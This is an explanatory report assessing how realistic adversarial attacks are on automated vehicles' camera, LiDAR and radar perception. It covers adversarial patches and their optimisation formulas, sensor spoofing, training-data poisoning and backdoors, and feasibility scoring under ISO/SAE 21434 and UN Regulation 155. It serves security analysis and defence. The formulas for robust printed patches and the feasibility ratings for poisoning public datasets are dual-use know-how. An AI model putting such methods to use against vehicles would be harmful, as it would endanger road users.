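# Adversarial attacks on learned perception in automated driving: which attack interfaces are realistic

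## How does an automated vehicle perceive the road, and where can an attacker reach it?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software relies on sensors, mainly cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance), and on neural networks that use the sensor readings to identify what is on the road, such as cars, pedestrians and red lights. These networks learn to recognise objects from labelled examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Since 2013 researchers have known that networks trained this way can fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail. An adversarial attack on a vehicle's perception exploits that weakness, or a weakness in the sensors themselves, so that the vehicle misses something real or reacts to something that is not there. Researchers have published dozens of such attacks, but it is much less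 clear how many of them someone outside a laboratory could carry out against a working vehicle.

The number of possible targets is growing. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service in three more American cities in September 2026, for a total of 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars that October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

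### Driver assistance and driverless service

Most automated vehicles on the road are ordinary cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis, and the difference matters for any attack. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from level 0 to level 5. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a security survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", summarises the grades. At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, it controls both, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. At level 3, the driver may look away until the system prompts them to take over. Level 4, which includes robotaxis, needs no driver within set operating conditions, such as a particular area. Level 5 would need no driver anywhere.

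A supervising driver who notices in time can overrule a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle or speeds up at an altered sign, but a driverless car has no one to do this. An attacker also has an easier goal against a driverless car, because stopping it can do enough harm. Shen and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of attack, in which a fake obstacle or a false red light strands a vehicle and blocks the traffic behind it.

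### From a stop sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. A lens in its camera focuses light from the sign onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell converts the light into an electrical signal, and the camera's electronics turn the signals into an image, which is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Software then filters the image, corrects it for the camera's position and aligns it in time with data from the other sensors.

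In the next step, detection, a neural network takes in the grid and outputs a set of objects, each with a box around it, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). Software normally discards detections that score below a threshold. An attacker can therefore make the sign disappear from the output by pushing its score below the threshold, without erasing it from the image.

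Tracking links the detections from successive images into one lasting object. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a camera that takes 30 images a second records one about every half metre. A sign that comes into range at 60 metres will appear in more than 100 images before the car passes it. A tracker can keep following the sign even if detection fails in a few of those images, so an attack that works on a single photograph may have no effect on the car.

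Prediction estimates what other road users will do, such as whether the pedestrian beside the sign will move. Localisation works out the car's own position from satellite signals, motion sensors and often a detailed map. Planning combines all this into a path, here ending at the stop line, with a speed at each point. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres, so if the network first reports the sign at 20 metres, the car cannot stop smoothly in time. Control then turns the path into commands for throttle, steering and brakes.

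Khan and colleagues point out that this chain assumes each module can rely on the output of the one before it. If the detector reports no stop sign, the planner receives no input that would make it stop. An alternative design, end-to-end driving, trains one network to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. In 2022, Shen and colleagues described it as suitable only for demonstrations, but that is no longer true.

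### Cameras, LiDAR, radar and fusion

Cameras are cheap, and they capture the colour and text that distinguish a stop sign from other objects. They work poorly in darkness and bad weather, and a single camera does not measure distance directly.

A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from a point 30 metres away, and many such points make up a three-dimensional "point cloud". LiDAR works at night, but heavy rain, fog and snow can degrade it. Radar sends out radio waves in sweeps of changing frequency and compares the outgoing wave with the returning one to measure both distance and speed. It works well in fog and rain but produces a much coarser picture. Many cars also carry ultrasonic sensors for parking.

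Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate of the surroundings. Early fusion merges raw data, and mid-level fusion merges the features that networks have extracted from each sensor's data. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and software matches the lists, for instance by checking whether a LiDAR box overlaps a camera box. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) argues that the type of fusion changes what an attacker can achieve. In early and mid-level fusion, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared representation before any independent check, while late fusion keeps separate results that software can compare.

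Manufacturers use very different sets of sensors. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on a recent Tesla, and 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system. A successful attack on one of these cars is therefore little evidence that the same attack would work on the other, and a failed attack is little evidence that it would fail.

### Why a small computed change can mislead a network

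A trained network is a long calculation with fixed coefficients. Anyone who knows the coefficients can calculate whether slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the score for "stop sign", then shift every pixel in the harmful direction at once. The result is an adversarial example, an input built to make a trained model give a wrong output. The American standards institute NIST (2025) credits two research groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, with finding this method independently in 2013.

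A simple model shows how small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds the results, and every weight has the same size *w*, but some are positive and some negative. If each input with a positive weight is raised by a small amount ε and each input with a negative weight is lowered by ε, the output rises by *n*ε*w*. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the output typically moves by only √*n* · ε*w*. The computed changes therefore move the output about √*n* times as far as random noise of the same strength. For a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, which has 270,000 numbers, that is about 520 times as far.

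Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model for the same trick to work on them. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is a single line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here x is the image, l its correct label, θ the network's coefficients, and J the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the slope of that error with respect to each pixel, and η is the change the attacker adds to the image. In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, a study from the French research project PRISSMA, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues describe this method and slower ones that repeat the step many times to find a better change.

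Attacks of this kind are evasion attacks, which manipulate the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. On the road, they usually aim either to make the system miss a real object (a hiding attack) or to make it report one that is not there (an appearing attack).

An attacker at the roadside, however, cannot edit pixels directly and has to alter the physical world so that the right pixels change, and keep changing correctly as the car approaches and the light shifts. Shen and colleagues call this a semantic gap between what an attacker controls, such as stickers or laser beams, and what the network receives. Physical attacks often use bold printed patterns rather than invisible changes.

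### What the attacker knows

The calculation above needs the network's coefficients. NIST calls this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the structure but not the coefficients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box tests help find out how bad the worst case is. A stranger beside the road is normally a black-box attacker, since manufacturers tend not to publish the networks in their cars.

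One way around this is to query the target repeatedly and adjust the input after each answer. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, but they assume a target that answers on demand, as an online service does. An attacker can't query a passing robotaxi this way, but the owner of a car that displays the signs it has recognised can, though slowly.

The other way is a transfer attack. The attacker computes a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then tries it on the unknown target. Szegedy's group found that a fairly large share of adversarial examples also fooled networks with different settings and different training data. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Success is far from guaranteed, and NIST cites research that ties it to how vulnerable the target is and how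 complex the surrogate is.

Papernot and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a surrogate on the target's outputs. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues recount that random noise did not work for queries because it resembled nothing the target normally processes. The attackers therefore had to generate inputs to explore where the target's outputs changed.

What attackers are assumed to know also differs by sensor. In the 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 that Khan and colleagues reviewed, black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar tends to assume white-box knowledge.

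### Six attack interfaces

An attack interface is the point where an adversary's influence enters the driving system. The most exposed is the visible scene, which anyone with access to a street can reach. An attacker can alter a sign, lay something on the road, wear patterned clothing or drive a decorated car in front of the target. The best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern computed to cause errors in a vision model. Some attacks need no pattern. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) concerns flaws in planning software that an attacker can trigger with ordinary objects, such as dumped cardboard boxes or bicycles parked at the roadside. These objects look innocent, and the attacker needs no access to the car's internals.

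Sensor spoofing means sending false physical signals into a sensor, such as laser pulses into a LiDAR or radio waves into a radar. The attacker must be within range, often with a clear line of sight, and have suitable equipment and the skill to use it. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as low for a printed patch against a camera, medium for a calibrated laser against LiDAR, and medium to high for radar.

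An attacker who can touch the sensor housing may need no electronics. Tape or paint over a lens affects every image until someone removes it. Passers-by can reach a robotaxi that has stopped at the kerb, and cleaners, mechanics and parking attendants may be alone with a car for hours. This interface has received little attention in the literature; Gupta and Passerone mention interference with exposed sensors only as one form of physical access.

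Some vehicles also receive radio messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment about positions, speeds and hazards. Anyone nearby with a transmitter can try to jam these messages or replay old ones. Digital certificates help receivers reject unauthorized senders, but an authorized vehicle can still send false information. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues describe an "illusion attack", in which someone alters a vehicle's sensor readings so that it broadcasts a traffic event that never happened. Checking the message's signature does not expose this attack, because the signature is valid. Vehicles that do not use such messages are not exposed to these attacks.

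The vehicle's own software is harder to reach from the street. Its computers commonly communicate over the CAN bus, a 1980s network design without authentication or encryption. An attacker who controls one component can therefore use it to send messages that the others cannot verify. The owner and the repair workshop have physical access to this network, but a remote intruder must first break in through one of the car's wireless or internet connections.

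Training data and model updates are the attack interfaces furthest from the road. In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered or mislabelled samples to the training set. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the original data and Δ is the attacker's additions. These additions must be few and ordinary enough to pass the developer's checks. A poisoned model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular sticker. NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the later input, so someone must also put the sticker on a sign. Employees, contractors, suppliers of ready-made models and intruders on the developer's servers could all reach this interface. They are few compared with the people who can reach a road sign, but a single corrupted model could be installed across a whole fleet.

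### Two threat models compared

Gupta and Passerone's threat model has three attack surfaces: data, model and input. They derived these by matching sixteen known points of attack on biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, to the parts of a vehicle's vision system. Across the three surfaces they place eight attack vectors. Four can directly corrupt what the vehicle perceives: data poisoning, logic corruption (tampering with a model's parameters or structure), evasion, and man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept and alter data in transit. The other four mainly steal information: data exfiltration, model extraction, membership inference (finding out whether a given item was in the training data), and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Model extraction can also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack, because the copied model is an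 excellent surrogate for the original.

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues instead classify attackers by position, with three remote threat agents (a radio attacker, a rogue station that sends traffic messages, and an internet attacker) and four local ones (a rogue user, a rogue administrator, someone on the in-car network, and a roadside attacker). The two schemes correspond to the six interfaces roughly as follows.

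| Attack interface | Surface and vector in Gupta and Passerone | Main threat agents in Cassou-Mounat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | Input: evasion | Roadside attacker |
| Signals sent to a sensor | Input: evasion | Roadside attacker |
| Contact with the sensor housing | Input: evasion | Roadside attacker |
| Messages from other vehicles | Input: man-in-the-middle | Radio attacker, rogue station |
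| The vehicle's own software | Model: logic corruption; input: man-in-the-middle | In-car network attacker, rogue user, rogue administrator, internet attacker |
| Training data or updates | Data: poisoning; model: logic corruption | Internet attacker, rogue user, rogue administrator |

The French scheme is good at showing which agents cannot reach a component. It lists a possible route to environment perception for all seven agents, but a route to the server that distributes model updates for only three: the internet attacker, the rogue user and the rogue administrator. It is too coarse for roadside attacks, because it treats a person with paint and a person with a laser as the same agent. It also gives the roadside attacker no route into the data that vehicles collect for later training. This looks like an omission, since an altered sign would appear in the recordings of every car that passed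 it.

Gupta and Passerone argue that the input surface is the most exposed in practice, because patches, printed signs and light sources are cheap and require no access to the model. They base this on the access and effort that published attacks require, not on tests of vehicles. The count by Khan and colleagues is consistent with this, since 41 of 48 studies manipulated sensor input. But researchers can also get a printed sign more easily than a manufacturer's training data, so the count may reflect their convenience as much as the danger.

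## What makes an attack on a driving system count as realistic?

A judgement about whether an attack is realistic has to cover the effort it takes, how far it scales, and how strong the evidence is that it works. Anyone on the pavement can reach a stop sign, but making a car ignore it may take months of work, rare skills or information that the manufacturer keeps secret. The attack may also affect only one car, or it may have worked only on photographs. The car industry already has a standard method for assessing the effort.

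### Scoring the effort

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It has manufacturers identify the damage an attacker could cause and the possible routes to it. Manufacturers rate the damage from negligible to severe and the attack feasibility of each route from very low to high, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard gives three example rating methods but doesn't require any of them. The most detailed, described in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), adds up points for five factors.

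| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item, meaning how closely guarded the necessary information is | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
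| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Points increase unevenly, so an attack that takes five weeks instead of four scores 13 points more, which can move it from high to low feasibility.

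The other two example methods in the standard are cruder. One rates attacks only by the attacker's position, with network attacks rated high, adjacent ones medium, local ones low and physical ones very low. The other uses a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. An attack that needs physical access can score at most 0.91, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating, whatever the target. Breier and Hou object to this because an unlocked test port on a car's computer gets the same rating as a well-protected chip.

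These labels are also hard to apply to roadside attacks. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't touch the car or use a network. An analyst who labels this attack "physical" gets a very low rating, and one who labels it "adjacent" gets a medium rating, without either analyst examining what the sticker does.

An attack can be realistic even if the attacker has to be nearby. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) examined 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the automotive sector from February 2024 to March 2025. Most of the cases required physical access or at least proximity, for example over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, according to heise online's *BSI*. Because the count mixes vulnerabilities with actual incidents, it is better evidence of where weaknesses are found than of where criminals attack.

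The five-factor method avoids the automatic "very low", but its result for the same weakness depends heavily on which attacker the analyst assumes. Breier and Hou describe an electromagnetic pulse that makes a vehicle computer skip a security check at startup. Developing this attack for the first time scores 27 points, which is very low feasibility. Repeating the published procedure on one's own car scores 11, which is high, and doing it unnoticed to a stranger's car scores 21, which is low.

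Smart-card certifiers deal with this by rating the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. Breier and Hou recommend rating a known attack by the effort of repeating it, because a car can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives published methods time to spread. They also propose ruling out an attack if some other route causes at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors, since the attack then adds no risk. Critics of adversarial patches make a similar argument when they say a vandal could simply deface the sign, but it holds only if the consequences are the same.

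A single number may not be enough to measure effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort of a backdoor attack on a network that classifies German traffic signs. They poisoned half the training images, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, about 17 minutes, 9% of a desktop computer's processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no common scale for these measures, so they left them separate. The figures cover only the computer work and leave out the hard part, which is getting hold of half of a manufacturer's training data.

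### What manufacturers have to assess

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of a rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to carry out these assessments. Where it applies, a new vehicle type needs cybersecurity approval. The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", put proportionate protections in place and test them. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

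The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle of the type. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat listed in the regulation's fifth annex. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, describes the process as an audit in which officials assess the management system and interview the people involved. The regulation does not prescribe a scoring method. ISO/SAE 21434 appears only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's assessors should know.

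The list of threats covers computers and communications thoroughly, including forged messages, tampered updates, dishonest staff with access to the manufacturer's servers, and compromised parts from suppliers. It gives sensors much less attention. One entry covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which would plausibly include a laser or radio transmitter aimed at a car. The prescribed protection is "security controls" on systems with remote access, which makes sense for a wireless key but does little against a beam of light. Another entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

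The list does not mention machine learning, training data or an altered road scene. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a stop sign leaves every component working as designed. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a careful one would consider such stickers, although no entry on the list requires it.

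A low feasibility rating can also reduce outside scrutiny, because the authority's tests focus on the risks the manufacturer assessed as high. If a manufacturer treats the sticker as a physical attack and uses one of the cruder rating methods, the attack may never be tested.

Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, also conclude that the regulation does not consider AI. They come from the BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. To help fill the gap, they drafted 50 requirements and tested three of them on a traffic-sign network. One limits worst-case error, for which they chose a minimum accuracy of 90%. The network's accuracy fell below that minimum both in simulated heavy rain (about 79%) and under an adversarial attack on the image files (about 21%). A follow-up project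 was meant to produce concrete test criteria, according to B2B Cyber Security.

### Access that attackers rarely have

Many published attacks look feasible because they assume access that real attackers lack. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. For attacks that don't need access to the model itself, the figure rises to 34.6%.

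Respondents tended to set either a very low query limit or no limit. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. The attacks in eight of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison need 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents allowed.

The gap is just as wide for training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 alter between 10% and 30% of the training set, yet 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to theirs. An attacker could poison data from public sources instead, but for about half the respondents such data makes up less than a tenth of the training set, or none of it, which is too little for those attacks. However, 48.1% of respondents adapt a model that someone else has trained, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in the original model.

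Fewer than one in ten of these respondents worked in the automotive industry. The surveyed systems most like a passing car are the 7.4% that accept inputs from outsiders but return no outputs. Grosse and colleagues want more research on transfer attacks against such systems.

### Repeating a published attack

A realistic attack also has to work for people other than its inventors. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with GRAPHITE, a method for computing adversarial patches that make a network misread a traffic sign. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* divides feasibility into reproducibility (whether another expert can obtain the published results) and applicability (whether the attack works outside controlled conditions).

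Reproducing the GRAPHITE attack took Hamon and Junklewitz a lot of work. The paper left out some settings and the published code had faults, so they wrote their own version. It fooled the network in 75.4% of digitally varied views of the signs, close to the published 77.5%. When they varied the views in ways the attack was not designed for, the rate fell to 55.0%. They suspect that GRAPHITE is partly tuned to the variations its inventors chose.

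To test applicability, the researchers simulated the errors introduced by printing a patch, sticking it on a sign and viewing it through a camera from the road. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 23% with a change of perspective alone, and to between 7% and 18% when several effects were combined. They then stuck printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The patches still worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but changes in distance or angle, which both vary continuously as a car approaches a sign, had a strong effect. A small adjustment of the camera could decide whether the attack worked.

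Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks are not easy on real roads without significant resources and knowledge. They had expertise in both AI and cybersecurity and full knowledge of the target network, so an attacker without these advantages would find it harder still. But they tested only one method in limited time, and a better pattern might still work when the angle changes. Much of their effort also went into programming, which someone only has to do once, so their study is good evidence of how hard the attack is for the first attacker but weak evidence of how hard it is for someone who downloads a finished design.

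The JRC's earlier briefing, *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), is less sceptical. It followed a 2021 report by the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on weaknesses in vehicles' AI components. The briefing accepts that sign attacks may be hard to carry out, but notes that researchers have succeeded against commercial vehicles in controlled settings. It adds that attackers don't need to know the AI system's inner design if they can get into the car's computer system and watch the outputs. That is a big condition, which someone who has only a sticker and no other access does not meet.

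### Four kinds of scalability

None of the five factors in ISO/SAE 21434 measures how many cars an attack affects. Breier and Hou add a separate check for whether the result applies to only one unit or extends to others, for example because a whole product line shares a secret key. Attacks on perception need finer distinctions because they can scale in four ways.

An artefact such as an altered sign can affect every passing car until someone removes it, even after the attacker has left. A person with a laser affects only the cars they aim at while they stand there. If 10,000 cars pass the sign each day and 2% of them run software that it fools, the sign affects 200 cars a day.

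One attack design can work on many models of car if it transfers well between their networks. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) notes that attacks aimed at one specific wrong answer transfer less well to unseen networks than attacks that accept any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a stop sign to be read as a particular speed limit will therefore probably fool fewer kinds of car than one who only wants it misread. Transfer matters less in a robotaxi fleet of near-identical cars, since a design that works on one should work on the rest.

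Attackers can also reuse one design in many places. A pattern is a file, so people in other cities can print it at almost no cost. Someone still has to put up each copy, with some risk of being caught. A laser attack is much harder to copy, because each site needs its own equipment and a skilled operator.

Finally, a single attack can affect a whole fleet. The JRC briefing describes an attacker who breaks into the connection between vehicles and their manufacturer and inserts corrupted data into the training process. The manufacturer then sends the altered model to its vehicles in normal over-the-air updates.

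Attacks that scale in these ways often require access that is harder to get. Almost anyone can reach a road sign, but altering it affects only a single stretch of road, while few people could corrupt an update for a whole fleet. A backdoor falls somewhere in between, because each use of it also needs a trigger on the road. Some attackers don't need scale, such as a person who wants to strand one robotaxi outside one building and needs the attack to work there only once.

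### How strong is the demonstration?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues sort published attacks into four levels of concreteness. The first level covers attacks on a type of algorithm that cars use, but performing an unrelated task such as face detection. The second covers attacks on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs. The third covers tests on a vehicle or similar testbed, and the fourth covers reported vulnerabilities that affect vehicles on the road. Most of the attacks in their tables reach only the second level. The fourth-level entries are incidents that probably involved no attacker, and the researchers knew of no real case of poisoning.

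Their level for vehicle tests includes both a small model car in a laboratory and a car straight from the showroom. For comparing attack interfaces, a ranking with five steps is more useful, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Dataset.** The attack fools a network on stored images or point clouds. The researchers usually choose the network, and nothing has to survive printing, weather or movement.
2. **Simulator.** A virtual car drives through a virtual scene. This allows a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors see next. But simulated light and simulated sensors may behave differently from real ones.
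3. **Test track.** Real sensors record a real object or signal at changing distances. The driving software is often a research system that the attackers know well.
4. **Car on sale.** The target is a production vehicle with its own undisclosed software, including any tracking and sensor fusion that might correct a brief error. The test itself usually takes place on private ground.
5. **Public road.** The attack works in ordinary traffic, without control over the lighting, the other vehicles or the exact path of the target.

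The ranking covers where an attack worked, but the attack's effect is just as important. An attack succeeds at the model level if the network's output is wrong, and at the system level if the vehicle or its driver display does the wrong thing. Making a simulated car run a stop sign in a closed-loop test is a system-level success on the second step of the ranking. Fooling a production camera on a bench, outside its car, is only a model-level success, even though the hardware is real. An attack can therefore rank high for the realism of its setting without showing whether it would put anyone in danger.

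Results higher up the list are also narrower. A test on one production car applies to that car running the software it had at the time, and an update may remove the weakness or introduce a new one. Dataset studies can compare dozens of networks on thousands of images, so they show better how common a weakness is.

### Rating three attacks

Experts who have rated the feasibility of attacks on driving systems disagree. Alagarswamy and colleagues graded attacks on ten driving functions by their scalability, the demonstrations available and the access they require. They rated attacks on lane keeping and traffic-sign display as simple; those on collision avoidance, lane changing and road-user detection as medium; those on adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation as complex; and those on route planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction as unrealistic. The grades are relative,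 and their purpose was to help pick a convenient function for testing audit rules. Each grade also combines three criteria, so readers cannot tell whether "simple" means easy to do, easy to scale or well documented.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated the feasibility of threats to camera perception in cars at automation levels 3 and 4. They rated a crafted object in the scene and an adversarial sticker on a vehicle as medium, because both require someone to be physically present. They rated poisoned training data as high, because they considered it easy to inject. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

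Scoring the five factors separately helps to explain such disagreements. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from any published assessment. They cover three attacks: a computed pattern on a stop sign, aimed at a commercially available car whose network the attacker does not know; a roadside laser aimed at the LiDAR of passing cars; and a backdoor planted through training data.

| Attack and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total and feasibility |
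|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sign, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24, low |
| Printed sign, follower with a finished design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
| Roadside laser, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34, very low |
| Roadside laser, follower | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 18, medium |
| Poisoned data, intruder at the manufacturer | 19 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 44, very low |
| Poisoned data, employee with access | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18, medium |
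| Poisoned data, contributor to a public dataset | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11, high |

The first attacker's score for the printed sign is based on the difficulty Hamon and Junklewitz had, and it depends heavily on the time estimate. If the work takes a month instead of several, the time score drops from 17 to 4 and the total to 11, which counts as high feasibility. The follower needs only a printer and a minute beside the sign. The laser attacker scores nothing for knowledge because anyone can buy a LiDAR unit of the same type and study it. But even a follower of this attack needs purpose-built equipment, the skill to use it and a clear view of the target, so publication makes less difference to the laser attack than to the sign attack.

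The rating of a data-poisoning attack depends mainly on how the attacker reaches the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads manipulated images to a training dataset, which resembles the last row of the table and gets the same rating. An attack by an intruder at the manufacturer scores 33 points more, although it is technically the same kind of attack. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* also describes poisoning as more likely when developers use data or pre-trained models from outside. An assessment of a particular manufacturer should therefore start with where its training data comes from.

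All of these totals measure the effort an attempt takes, assuming it succeeds. The follower's single point for the printed sign depends on somebody already having a pattern that fools this particular car as it drives past, and only tests on cars can show whether such a pattern exists.

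## How can a printed pattern make a camera network misread the road?

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel of a single image. A printed pattern can cover only an object's surface, must use colours that ink can reproduce, and has to work across many images, so researchers include these limits when they compute the pattern.

### Computing the pattern

The attacker starts by choosing a wrong output for the network to produce. For a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, that output might be "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. A detector also locates objects, so the target in a hiding attack is a confidence score near zero for the real object, and the target in an appearing attack is a box and a label where there is no object.

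The attacker next defines a loss, a number that falls as the network's output approaches the chosen error. With white-box access, the attacker then adjusts the pattern in small steps until the loss stops falling.

A pattern optimized on only one image is fragile. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) showed a picture of a cat that a network labelled as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% undid the effect. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) proposed a remedy called expectation over transformation. At each step, the computer generates versions of the scene with different distances, angles, lighting and camera noise, then adjusts the pattern to lower the average loss across them.

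Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined the same kind of averaging with limits on area and colour. They look for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS(δ) + 𝔼ᵢ [ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* ) ]

The last term makes the network misread the sign. Each xᵢ is a real photograph of the sign or a synthetic variation of one. The mask M is a grid with ones where the pattern may go and zeros everywhere else, which keeps the pattern on the sign and can give it the shape of graffiti. Tᵢ warps the pattern to fit image i, so that it tilts when the sign tilts. The network f processes the result, J measures how far its output is from the wrong answer y*, and 𝔼ᵢ is the average over all the images.

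The first term, ‖M · δ‖ₚ, measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping it small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies that colour's distances to every printable colour, then adds up the products. If a printer has only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey point contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a black point contributes nothing because one of its distances is zero. Many later methods add a total variation term, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, since fine detail blurs at a distance.

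Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to change the object more to work across a wider range of conditions, which is why physical patterns tend to be bold. A pattern can also have a low average loss across those conditions and still fail in some of them. For example, it may work at fifteen distances out of twenty, but the car can still read the sign correctly from the other five.

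### Can a print fool a moving camera?

In July 2017, it was still reasonable to doubt that a printed pattern could make a camera network misread the road. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car and computed adversarial versions with three single-image methods. They printed these on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to represent distances of several metres from a full-sized sign. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO recognised 29% of the prints made with one of the methods and 65% of unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, it recognised 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances.

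The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so few detections remained for an attack to suppress. One set of prints, computed against a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. None of the three methods accounted for changes in distance, so the experiment could not rule out that a method that did would work.

OpenAI replied within days with images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles. Athalye and colleagues then tested 1,000 adversarial images under 1,000 random variations each, and on average the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. These were white-box attacks on a classifier of everyday objects, but they showed that changes of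 viewpoint do not reliably defeat such attacks.

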